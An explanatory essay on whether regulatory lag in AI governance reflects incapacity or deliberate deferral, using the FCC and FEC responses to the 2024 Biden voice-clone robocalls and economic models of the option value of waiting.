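# Is regulatory lag in AI governance a failure to keep pace or a choice to wait?

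## What does it mean to say that regulation lags behind AI?

Regulatory lag is the time between the recognition of a risk and the point when a binding rule on that risk applies. In the usual account of lag in artificial intelligence (AI), a company releases a system, researchers or journalists find that it causes harm, and years pass before any public body requires the company to address the harm. Regulators are the public bodies that write or enforce such rules. Legislatures, which pass the statutes that regulators work under, can also be slow, but for different reasons.

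The length of a regulatory lag does not show its cause. A regulator may be late because it could not have acted sooner or because it chose to wait. In both cases, outsiders see a known risk and no rule, so people who agree on every date can still disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

Economists originally used "regulatory lag" without implying criticism, to describe delays in adjusting the prices of electricity, gas and telephone monopolies. A regulator sets these prices according to the company's costs and then leaves them unchanged until the next review. If a company finds a way to save $5 million a year three years before that review, it keeps $15 million before the regulator lowers the price. A regulator who adjusted the price at once would take away the saving and the company's reason to look for one. The delay is therefore useful up to a point, though customers wait for their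 share of the saving and the company bears the loss when costs rise. A delay in regulation is not necessarily a failure, but this argument does not by itself justify delay in AI, because a late safety rule gives a company no comparable reason to make its product safer.

### From a risk to a binding rule

Suppose researchers show that software for ranking job applicants marks women down. Unless existing law already covers the case, a legislature has to pass a statute. Legislators draft a bill, hold hearings, bargain and vote, often in two chambers. In the European Union, the Commission proposes the law, and the Parliament and the member states' governments both have to agree. Legislators rarely settle the details. They may require ranking software to be accurate and fair, and leave a regulator to work out what that means.

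The regulator then writes a rule. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments, answers them, issues a final text and often defends it in court. An engineer at the software company may still not know what to measure, so technical standards bodies, where company engineers do much of the drafting, supply test methods and thresholds. The rule then applies from a date that lawmakers set some way ahead to give companies time to prepare. Lawmakers can move that date, as the European Union did in 2026 when it postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

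Someone then has to enforce the rule. On the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018), Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, gives the example of hundreds of "rogue" clinics selling stem cell treatments. The official responsible at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the *New York Times* that the agency didn't "have the bandwidth" to pursue them all at once.

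Legislatures and agencies are slow for different reasons. A legislature can take up almost any subject and need not explain why it leaves one alone, but it needs votes to act. An agency can use only the powers that a statute gives it, so it may know exactly what it wants to do and still be unable to do it. In *Serviceable Truths* (2015), the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff discusses two US Supreme Court cases on greenhouse gases. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Environmental Protection Agency had refused a petition to regulate the gases. The Court held that the agency had the authority to regulate them and needed adequate reasons for declining. If the science was too uncertain for a judgment, the agency had to say so. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the agency had tried to adjust the emission thresholds in the Clean Air Act to suit greenhouse gases, and the Court held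 that an agency may not rewrite a statute's clear terms. No American court can order Congress to explain why it did not pass a bill, so an agency's inaction is usually easier to investigate than a legislature's.

The start of a lag is harder to date than its end because it depends on who has to recognise the risk, whether one laboratory, most of the field or the regulator. In *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier*, Rejeski writes about nanotechnology and separates the lag between recognising risks and trying to manage them from earlier lags. He also gives an estimate that precautionary testing would take between 34 and 53 years. If a lag is measured only from when the evidence is complete, almost any lag can be made to disappear.

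### How the idea took hold

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to steer early on, when nobody knows its effects. By the time the effects are plain, an economy has grown up around it and it is hard to change. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), which quotes this passage, treats the Collingridge dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than law can adapt to it. But faster lawmaking would solve only the pacing problem. A legislature that could pass a statute overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know what to put in the statute.

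The image of a race owes more to Larry Downes, an American writer on technology and business, who proposed a "law of disruption" in 2009: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". If that is right, the gap has to widen, since something that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten. Thierer quotes Downes in the Technology Liberation Front article on the clinics and supports the claim with the cost of sequencing a human genome, which fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in about two decades. But prices are a poor measure of how much work lawmakers have to do. Cheaper genome tests raise some new legal questions, such as who may order one and who keeps the data, but the number of questions doesn't grow in proportion to the fall in price.

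Gary Marchant, an American law professor, developed the idea of the pacing problem in a 2011 book that he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. In his account, technology speeds up while legislatures gridlock and added procedure slows agencies, which US lawyers call ossification. As a result, some technologies fall under obsolete rules and others under none. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Marchant on biotechnology, where regulators had to apply outdated statutes or improvise with guidance. The Yale bioethicist Wendell Wallach grants that "there has always been a pacing problem" but worries that the pace has now risen sharply. Thierer remarks that many advocates of innovation see it more as a "pacing benefit". He thinks their intuition is generally sound, although he wants soft law (guidance, codes and standards without direct legal force) to fill the gap.

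Many people who work on AI policy believe that regulation lags behind AI. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi from mid-2024, a survey in several rounds that maps where experts agree and disagree. European specialists rated how likely AI was to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving regulatory gaps. Of those who answered, 81% said likely or very likely, and nobody said unlikely.

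That 81% represents about 18 people. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part over both rounds, but only 22 answered the first, which contained this question, and only two of those 22 came from industry. They were giving an opinion about the coming decade, not measuring a lag. The phrase "too fast for governments to keep up" also includes an explanation, so respondents who thought that governments were choosing to wait could not choose that answer. Some of the written comments were more sceptical than the score. One respondent called lag "an old argument and not universally true", and the panel also heard that the AI Act took years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed and too early.

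### Why a rule might be late

Incapacity means that a regulator lacks the staff, knowledge, legal power or procedure to act sooner. The FDA had too few staff to deal with the clinics, and the EPA had too little legal power in 2014.

Strategic deferral means that a regulator able to act decides to wait, perhaps to learn more. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024), a review of AI rules and standards, attributes most delay to the time it takes to understand a technology's safety and ethical consequences. Its cautionary example is the early railway, when some people thought that riding a fast train, or even watching one, could cause mental unrest. It also says that lawmakers often lack a basic understanding of the technology, which is closer to incapacity. Whether a regulator's ignorance counts as deferral or incapacity depends largely on whether it could find out what it needs to know and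 is trying to.

A regulator may also wait for political reasons, for instance to spare an industry or to get past an election. Genetic engineering in the 1970s shows how hard it can be to distinguish political delay from waiting to learn. In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and recommended safety guidelines for their own experiments. *CRISPR Democracy* (Hurlbut, Saha and Jasanoff, Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) argues that for many US biomedical scientists self-regulation was a tactic for avoiding premature legislation, and that it worked. Congress passed no national statute. Members who held back in those years may have trusted the scientists to know the risks, or may not have wanted to get in the way of a promising industry.

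In a deadlock, whoever blocks a rule has made a choice, but the legislature as a whole has not decided to wait. A majority may want the rule and fail to get it past a second chamber, a committee chair or a veto.

These causes reinforce one another. If legislators cannot agree on a budget, their agency goes short of staff, so deadlock in the legislature causes incapacity at the agency. Marchant's version of the pacing problem covers both, but they need different remedies, because hiring more engineers at the agency would not help pass a stalled bill.

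### Does law really come second?

All of this assumes that technology arrives first and law follows. Jasanoff, who founded and directs Harvard's programme in science and technology studies, rejects that picture. The abstract for her November 2025 Oxford lectures, in University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*, says it "profoundly misrepresents" how science, technology and law relate. In her view they shape one another from the start, and her *Law, Science, and Technology* names intellectual property, liability for harm and constitutional ideas among the ways this happens. Anh Nguyen of the University of Amsterdam, writing for UTS (2026), similarly argues that patents, export controls and public purchasing already affect who can access and who controls quantum technologies that have no market yet.

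In her 2009 essay *Governing innovation*, Jasanoff writes that regulation comes into play only after the important design choices have been made. Her example is crop biotechnology, where early risk analysts concentrated on human health and overlooked subsistence farming, food security and the ownership of biological materials. So regulation can address one risk of a technology on time and another decades late.

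Dickinson, who teaches law at the University of Nebraska, also disputes the premise that regulation lags, arguing that general law already covers most of what is new. He says legislators didn't need to write a new defamation law when ChatGPT falsely claimed that an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law requires publication and fault, but has never required a human author, and a company is at fault if it designed the system defectively or kept publishing the statement after learning of it. Dickinson worries instead about rules that come too soon. He gives the example of elevators, to which courts applied the ordinary duty of care before legislatures added many detailed statutes, including one in New York that barred women from operating an elevator before seven in the morning.

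Dickinson concedes that some cases are hard. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the cause may lie in the code, the training data or an interaction between subsystems, and a court looking for fault may not find any. Courts also act mostly after the harm. The threat of damages gives a company some reason to test its system before release, but no guidance on which tests to run. General law also becomes outdated. Congress wrote the Copyright Act of 1976 in technology-neutral terms, as Dickinson recounts, but home video recorders and digital streaming then produced unforeseen disputes. Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, concluded in 2007 that drafting techniques of this kind are ineffective once the technology changes.

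Even if Jasanoff and Dickinson are right that AI does not arrive in a legal vacuum, regulation can still lag in the sense that people have recognised a risk but existing law does not oblige anyone to take the step that would reduce it. For example, discrimination law may already forbid discriminatory results from the software that ranks job applicants, while no rule obliges the vendor to test for them. Anyone who claims that regulation lags because this duty to test is missing has to show that the general law falls short.

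Sometimes the duty exists but regulators don't enforce it. Ojanen and colleagues describe ChatGPT as hardly compatible with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, and complain of inaction. If they are right about the law, regulators have either failed to enforce it or decided not to, and a new statute would not fix that. This is not regulatory lag in the strict sense, because the binding rule applied four years before ChatGPT came out.

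## How can an observer tell whether a regulator cannot keep up or is choosing to wait?

To tell incapacity from strategic deferral, an observer has to find out how long each part of a delay took. There are up to five parts. Recognition lasts from a technology's first use until the regulator acknowledges the risk, and decision lasts from then until the regulator commits itself to a rule. Drafting ends with the final text, application ends when the rule's duties begin, and enforcement ends with the first serious action against someone who breaks them. Regulatory lag in the strict sense covers only decision, drafting and application, but a regulator can also lose years before it notices a risk or after its rule takes effect.

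| Part of the delay | What incapacity predicts | What strategic deferral predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Long, because nobody at the regulator collects or understands the data | Short, unless the regulator avoids looking |
| Decision | Short, unless the regulator lacks legal power | Long, because the regulator knows the risk and keeps the question open |
| Drafting | Long, because of few staff, heavy procedure or lawsuits | Short once the regulator has decided to act |
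| Application | Long, because standards or inspectors are not ready | Long even when preparations are complete |
| Enforcement | Slow for every kind of case | Slow only for selected kinds of case |

Deadlock mostly makes the decision take longer, and it leaves evidence such as tied votes and bills that pass only one chamber. None of these predictions is firm. A regulator that wants to wait can announce a rule and then draft it slowly, and one with too few experts may take a long time to decide because nobody there can judge the evidence.

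*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the delay differently, into three lags. Liu focuses mainly on how embodied AI, which acts through robots and other machines, affects work. Observational lag lasts until officials can reliably see where the machines are and what they do to people's jobs. If robots start carrying goods in a warehouse while staff still pick and pack them, employment statistics may not show the change, because they count jobs rather than tasks. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as a new enforceable duty or a formal review. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. Distributive lag runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to when help reaches the affected workers.

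Observational lag is close to recognition. Institutional lag covers the decision and possibly some drafting, but opening a formal review is enough to end it, and that can happen years before any rule applies. Distributive lag has no counterpart among the five parts because it concerns support for workers, not duties on companies. Liu proposes measuring each lag by the time it takes, and adds indicators such as how often companies report and what share of deployments the reports cover. The coverage figure is an improvement because a regulator is not fast if it responds within a month but knows about only a tenth of the robots in use. But none of these indicators measures what causes a lag.

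### Two commissions and a faked voice

In January 2024, before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received automated calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to stay at home and "save your vote". Two federal regulators that were already considering AI had reason to respond: the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls and broadcasting, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law.

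The FCC opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023. Reuters reported the fake Biden calls on 22 January 2024, and the commissioners adopted *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) on 2 February. This was a declaratory ruling, which explains how existing law applies. It held that a cloned voice is artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has consented. The ruling took effect on its release on 8 February, 17 days after the Reuters report.

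The FEC took much longer and did less. In June 2023 it deadlocked on a petition from the advocacy group Public Citizen. The group petitioned again on 13 July, asking for a rule stating that the law against "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers candidates' deliberately deceptive AI content. The FEC invited comments in August and received more than 2,000. On 19 September 2024, fourteen months after the second petition and less than seven weeks before the election, it declined to start a rulemaking. It instead issued an interpretive rule confirming that the existing ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) notes that this guidance binds nobody outside the agency. The guidance also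 leaves open whether a deepfake, a realistic AI-made recording or image, breaks the law when it makes an opponent appear to say something they didn't.

The FEC was asking for comments on deepfakes five months before the New Hampshire calls, so it already knew about the problem. Almost all the delay came in deciding what to do, and the FEC never began drafting the binding rule that Public Citizen wanted. That fits deferral or deadlock, but it also fits a regulator without the legal power to act. Six further tests help to distinguish these explanations.

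### Does the regulator act quickly on other matters?

A regulator that is short of staff or slowed by procedure should be slow on every subject, so slowness on only one suggests a choice. The FEC (2024) was evidently able to finish a rule, since the day it turned down the AI petition it also approved two advisory opinions and a final rule on using campaign funds for candidates' security. The docket for the security rule dated from 2024, while the petition's dated from 2023.

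But the security rule was easier to adopt. It largely codified what earlier advisory opinions had allowed, and it gave candidates a freedom, whereas an AI rule would have restricted their speech. The FCC was not always so quick either. To make further rules on AI calls, it had to publish a proposal in August 2024 and go through the ordinary rulemaking process (FCC, 2024). Statistical studies of agency timing can supply a baseline, but the comparison works only between tasks of similar difficulty.

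### Does it leave existing powers unused?

If a statute plainly covers a problem and the regulator does not use it, the regulator is more likely choosing to wait than unable to keep up. If no statute covers the problem, the regulator lacks the power to act. The FCC could easily tell that the 1991 Act covered cloned voices, because the Act does not define "artificial", a cloned voice fits the ordinary meaning of the word, and no commenter on the inquiry opposed that reading.

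The FEC has a narrower statute. It bars candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for another candidate or party in a damaging way, and bars anyone from pretending to speak for one to raise money. A candidate who openly publishes a fake video of an opponent deceives voters, but does not obviously pretend to be the opponent's campaign. The FEC's Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, argued in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition* that the commission had no power over such videos. He cited a 1993 case in which the FEC found no violation in a satirical mailer that attributed false statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the real source. The Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, told Axios (2024) that the FEC's authority was "limited, but it's not nonexistent". Even Public Citizen accepted that the rule it sought would not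 reach outside groups, so the rule could have covered the New Hampshire calls only if a candidate or a candidate's agent had been responsible.

Regulators have a reason to read their powers narrowly when they are reluctant to act and broadly when they are eager to, as the EPA did with greenhouse gases in 2014. Doubts about legal authority are therefore more credible when they come from an official who is willing to act. Dara Lindenbaum, the Democrat who chaired the FEC in 2023, voted to advance the first petition but was "skeptical" that the commission had the authority, according to the law blog Inside Political Law (2023), so the legal obstacle was probably not just a pretext.

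### Does it miss deadlines or move them?

A regulator that cannot keep up tends to miss deadlines while still working towards them, while one that prefers to wait tends to postpone the deadline in advance or never set one. But a regulator that expects to be late may also postpone a deadline to avoid missing it, so an observer also needs to know how far the work has got.

Cooksey planned a vote on closing the petition for 15 August 2024. The commission cancelled that meeting, partly because a commissioner had asked to hold the item over (Cooksey, 2024, *Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on the Cancellation*). A vote planned for 29 August then slipped to mid-September (Spectrum News, 2024). A proposal already existed, so lack of staff does not explain these delays, which took up only five weeks of the fourteen months. The commission may not have been stalling either. In August Cooksey was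 proposing simply to close the petition, and by September two Democrats and two Republicans had worked out the interpretive rule together.

Cooksey asked for deferral much more openly when the rule was another agency's. In June 2024 the FCC was considering whether to require broadcasters to disclose AI-generated content in political advertisements. Cooksey (2024) wrote to its chairwoman that the FCC lacked the authority to require this. He urged that, if the FCC went ahead, it delay the effective date until after the 5 November election so as not to interfere with campaigns.

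### What does it do while it waits?

A regulator that is waiting to learn should be collecting evidence and have some idea of what would change its mind. One that lacks capacity and is trying to fix that should be hiring, or asking the legislature for money or powers. If a regulator does none of this, it is more likely to be delaying for political reasons, though one with no staff to spare might look equally idle.

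The FCC used its waiting time well. By 16 January 2024, several days before the fake Biden calls became news, 26 state attorneys general had told the commission, in response to its inquiry, that any AI-generated human voice should count as artificial. The ruling seemed to take only weeks because the commission had started work in November 2023.

The FEC also collected comments, but the comment period had ended by the autumn of 2023. The following August, Cooksey told Axios that the agency should "study how AI is actually used on the ground" before considering rules. Yet *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the FEC notice that closed the petition, announces no study, review date or condition for reopening the question. It commits the commission only to applying the statute case by case. The FEC could learn from deciding cases, but according to Cooksey it had not yet considered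 any enforcement matters or advisory opinions involving AI.

Activity can also mislead an observer, because a consultation takes little effort and looks like learning even when the people running it have already made up their minds.

### Do others facing the same technology act sooner?

If comparable bodies have already acted, a regulator cannot easily argue that the technology is too new to regulate. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024) noted that more than a dozen US states had legislated on AI in campaign advertising that year. So it was possible to write a law on political deepfakes, but the Federal Election Commission, unlike a state legislature, can only use the powers it already has.

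The FCC and the FEC are also an imperfect comparison. Both faced cloned voices in the same year, but the FCC was protecting people from calls they had not agreed to receive, while Public Citizen wanted the FEC to restrict what candidates say in campaigns, where constitutional protection of speech is strongest. Comparing regulators with similar powers is most informative, but even then the slower one may be waiting to see how the first rule turns out, which is a fairly sensible reason to defer.

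### What reasons does it give?

Regulators' stated reasons are easy to find, but regulators choose them with courts and critics in mind. Saying "we have no power" suggests that a regulator cannot act, and saying "it is too early" suggests that it is choosing to wait. Cooksey gave both kinds of reason in his concurring statement. He argued that the FEC lacked legal authority and technical expertise, that campaigns had used AI too little to provide evidence for a rule, that Congress was still debating the subject, and that regulation would threaten free speech.

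An observer can sort out mixed reasons by imagining each obstacle removed in turn. If Congress had given the FEC the power, Cooksey would still have had his objections about evidence and speech, and he wrote that each of his main grounds was sufficient alone. Lindenbaum and Broussard, by contrast, hoped Congress would pass wider legislation, so the limits of the statute may have mattered more to them. When commissioners vote the same way for different reasons, no single explanation fits the whole commission.

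The reasons a regulator leaves out can also be informative. The FEC's regulations allow it to consider "available agency resources" when it answers a petition, but in its notice the FEC cited no shortage of staff or money. It argued instead that the statute already covers every technology. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) reports that the commissioners approved this position by five votes to one. Commissioner Weintraub, who voted against it, said that the FEC could have issued a rule before the election if it had reacted more quickly. Her account suggests that procedure was not the obstacle, though she was on the losing side of the vote.

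Whether the FEC was unable or unwilling to act depends on the rule. It could not have imposed a ban on deceptive AI content that covered everyone who pays for a political advertisement, but it could probably have said when a candidate's deepfake counts as misrepresentation and whether a disclaimer cures it, and left a court to correct any mistake. Most of the commissioners chose to leave those questions for later cases.

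### Who chose the incapacity?

Agencies do not write their own statutes, set their own budgets or appoint their own members. When an agency cannot act, someone else may have chosen to keep it from acting. This possibility is the hardest problem for all six tests.

The FEC's later history illustrates the problem. The commission, which has six seats and needs four votes for most important decisions, lost its quorum, the minimum membership it needs to decide, at the end of April 2025. Without a quorum, it cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce campaign finance law, according to Garrett (2025) of the Congressional Research Service. By early December 2026 it had two commissioners and a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for bringing proceedings, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). When a political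 committee sued over the commission's alleged delay in handling a complaint, the commission answered with its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026).

Judged by its own conduct, the FEC of 2026 clearly cannot keep up, because it is slow on everything and its remaining members want to act. In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (Broussard, 2026), the chair urged the administration and the Senate to fill the seats. But the president waited until February 2026 to nominate two Republicans, and the Senate Rules Committee waited until 1 December to approve them, on a party-line vote. Democratic senators objected that a bipartisan commission was getting nominees from only one party. The commission could not act because elected politicians had not filled its seats.

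Those politicians may not have intended to delay rules on AI. An empty commission stops work on every part of campaign finance law, and they may not have considered AI at all. To conclude that a legislature chose to wait when an agency can't keep up, an observer needs evidence that the legislature knew about the risk, had the chance to provide the missing money, staff or powers, and could have agreed to do so but chose not to.

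Congress meets part of that standard on political deepfakes. Members introduced bills in 2023 that would have banned some deceptive AI content or told the FEC to write rules for it, so Congress knew about the risk and the gap in the FEC's powers. By August 2024 the Senate Rules Committee had passed several bills on AI and elections, but none had reached the floor. Without a floor vote, an observer cannot tell whether a majority preferred to wait or a willing majority could not get its bill to a vote.

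## When is waiting the better choice?

If a regulator could write a rule today but waits, people may come to harm in the meantime. But in a year or two, the regulator may know whether anyone needs the rule. The option value of waiting is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Economists first worked out the idea for decisions about whether to develop wilderness or build factories.

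Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Their problem, as Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it, is whether to develop a piece of land now or leave it wild and decide again later. Development is permanent. Suppose the land will be worth 60 if developed, and either 0 or 100 if left wild, with equal odds. A planner who goes by averages compares 60 with 50 and develops. A planner who first finds out what the wild land is worth keeps it when the answer is 100 and develops it otherwise, which yields 80 on average. Leaving aside what the land earns in the meantime, the option value is 20. In general it is

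E[max(developed, wild)] − max(E[developed], E[wild]),

where E stands for the average over what might happen. It is never negative, because a planner can always ignore what they learn.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in a 1994 book. A company that might build a factory can wait a year to see whether the price of its product rises, and build only if it does. Fisher compares the two approaches and concludes that waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something from it.

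Arrow and Fisher treated the development of natural areas as the irreversible act, so their argument favoured restricting it. Anyone who uses the argument to postpone an AI rule has to show that the rule is what is hard to undo.

### A worked example

Suppose that a technology has a 0.5 chance of being harmful. A rule would cost 40 and, if the technology is harmful, prevent harm of 100. Never regulating counts as zero. A regulator that acts now pays the 40 either way, so acting is worth

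0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10.

If the regulator waits for evidence, 20 of the harm happens first. But it then adopts the rule only if the technology proves harmful, so waiting is worth

0.5 × (100 − 20 − 40) = 20.

Waiting is the better choice because it saves 20 on average by avoiding an unnecessary rule, while the harm it allows averages only 10.

This assumes that the evidence arrives and that the regulator can still act on it. If both happen with probability q, and the regulator otherwise adopts no rule, waiting is worth 20q and beats acting now only when q exceeds 0.5. If the regulator has learned nothing by the second period, adopting the rule anyway adds no expected value, since 0.5 × 80 − 40 is zero.

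| Harm during the wait | Value of waiting if q = 1 | q needed to beat acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | above 0.33 |
| 10 | 25 | above 0.40 |
| 20 | 20 | above 0.50 |
| 30 | 15 | above 0.67 |
| 40 | 10 | none (a tie at q = 1) |
| 50 | 5 | none |

Once the harm during the wait reaches 40, even a regulator that is certain to learn and act gains nothing by waiting. A higher chance that the technology is harmful also favours acting now. If the harm during the wait stays at 20 and q is 1, acting now is better once that chance passes two-thirds.

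Another assumption in the example is that the cost of the rule can't be recovered. If the regulator could instead recover 20 of the 40 by repealing the rule after learning that the technology is harmless, the value of acting now would rise by 0.5 × 20, making it equal to the value of waiting. If repeal recovered more than half the cost, acting now would be better.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, finds the same reversal for pollution. Companies cannot recover what they spend on complying with a rule, which favours waiting, but the environmental damage may be permanent, which favours acting now. In his example, a rule costs $2 billion, and the government can adopt it now or wait ten years to decide. Waiting is worth $87 million more. When he halves the rate at which the pollutant disperses, so that the damage lasts longer, acting now is worth $162 million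 more. Acting now is also worth more, by $98 million, if he keeps the original rate but lets the government repeal the rule after ten years and recover 90% of its cost.

Economists disagree about which irreversibility usually matters more. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often outweigh irreversible environmental damage. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that irreversible climate damage typically dominates in realistic models, which supports an early carbon tax.

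Pindyck also finds that making the future cost of pollution more uncertain, without changing its average, raises the advantage of waiting from $87 million to $506 million. The same thing happens in the worked example if the chance of harm falls to 0.25 and the harm rises to 200, which leaves the average unchanged. If a fifth of the harm still happens during the wait, acting now is still worth 10, but waiting is worth 0.25 × (200 − 40 − 40) = 30, because the rule is now more likely to be unnecessary. So the possibility of a very large harm is not enough by itself to justify acting now. But this depends on the harm building up slowly enough for a late rule to stop most of it, and if all 200 arrives at once, waiting is worth nothing.

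### Should legislators hold back on AI?

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Will Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He argues that regulators hold a "regulatory real option", meaning they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. He thinks that when technology gets ahead of the law, the best response is often to leave the gap open.

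Rinehart (2025) wrote *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* as state legislators were filing AI bills at a record rate. The paper cites a count of 636 state AI bills in 2024 and another 444 pending before the end of January 2025. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the total had passed 1,200 and states had enacted almost 150 of the bills. Rinehart objected in particular to bills in Texas and Virginia that would have created new duties to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Federal agencies had already used existing law against Meta over bias in housing advertisements and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over unfair use of algorithms.

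These cases matter to his argument because a legislature loses little by waiting if existing law already prevents or compensates for most of the harm in the meantime. But Rinehart does not estimate how much harm existing law misses, and he says little about whether a legislature that waits will be able to act later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, treats a postponed decision as a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses and a real decision still to make.

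Not every regulator meets those conditions. The Federal Election Commission could in principle have revisited deepfakes, but its q is zero without a quorum.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue for delay because a statute is hard to repeal once businesses have reorganised around it and some have come to depend on it. They cite proposals in California and New York that used the computing power used to train a model as a sign of how dangerous it was. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold meant for a few exceptional models covers ordinary ones too. A rule can also spread beyond the place that adopted it. California's flammability standard for furniture in effect became a national one before people understood the possible health effects of the flame-retardant chemicals.

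If statutes are that hard to remove, an early mistake does more harm, which strengthens the case for waiting in the example. But the inertia that protects a bad statute can also stop a legislature from passing a good one later, which lowers q. Dickinson and Frazier worry less about this because they think legislators are too eager to act, but they note that many of the AI bills in Congress never got through their chambers.

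One argument for waiting is that courts could handle most of the regulation, because lawsuits bring out facts about failures that nobody could have predicted. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives this some theoretical support. In its model, making companies liable for harm outperforms restricting them in advance in many scenarios, although the result depends on the size of the harm relative to the benefits. Liability works less well if the harm exceeds what a company can pay or if victims cannot trace it to anyone.

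*Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Gibson and Tang (2025), uses the same theory to treat AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Because some of the possible harm is "near-existential", Gibson and Tang think policymakers should err on the side of caution, then monitor the results and revisit their decisions as evidence comes in. While Rinehart values the option to regulate later, Gibson and Tang also value the option to change or drop a rule after adopting it, which makes early action less risky.

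### Slower adoption or faster?

Waiting can mean postponing either a rule or the technology itself. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous, and their answer supports restrictions before anyone has proved harm.

In their model each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some probability, μ, that the new technology will bring a "disaster", which means that it turns out to have many harmful uses. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability. When the disaster comes, each sector that has switched has a probability η of being unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that there won't be one, and μ falls at the rate

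dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ),

where λ is how fast a disaster tends to arrive if one is coming. A sector should switch once its extra output exceeds μ × λ × η times the loss it would suffer by being stuck with the new technology. At first only the sectors with the least to lose should switch, and the others should follow as μ falls.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average of 20 years before it arrives if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. The planner's estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. If output grows at 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If growth with the new technology is 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a disaster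 would do more damage and a short delay matters less when the eventual gains are so large. The relationship reverses if the damage is small compared with what the technology produces.

The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, since nobody has measured the probabilities behind them. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they stress how uncertain such values are. Their point about companies depends less on the numbers. A company that bears only part of the damage switches too early, so a government can improve the outcome with a tax, or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low. A regulator that writes no rules while companies adopt AI at their own pace is doing the opposite of what the model implies it should.

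The economist Joshua Gans replied that all this depends on how people find out about harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives with time, however few sectors use the technology. They defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls their assumption "lab learning" and assumes instead that people discover harm only through use, and sooner if use is wider.

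To illustrate his two-period model, suppose AI brings benefits of 30 in each period and has a 0.4 chance of also causing harm of 100 in each. Using it for one period loses 10 on average, so a planner who expected to learn nothing would refuse. But a period of full use reveals whether the AI is harmful. With a probability of 0.6 it is safe and brings another 30 in the second period, which adds 18 on average. Ignoring discounting, the total is an expected gain of 8. So if the planner can withdraw the AI when it proves harmful, the information gained from using it makes adoption worthwhile.

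If adoption is permanent, there is a 0.4 probability that the planner bears a net loss of 70 in the second period too. This lowers the expected payoff by 28, turning the gain of 8 into a loss of 20. Gans agrees that an optimistic planner should slow down in that case, though a mildly pessimistic one may still allow some use in order to learn. If learning happens in the lab and adoption is reversible, learning gives no reason to go faster or slower.

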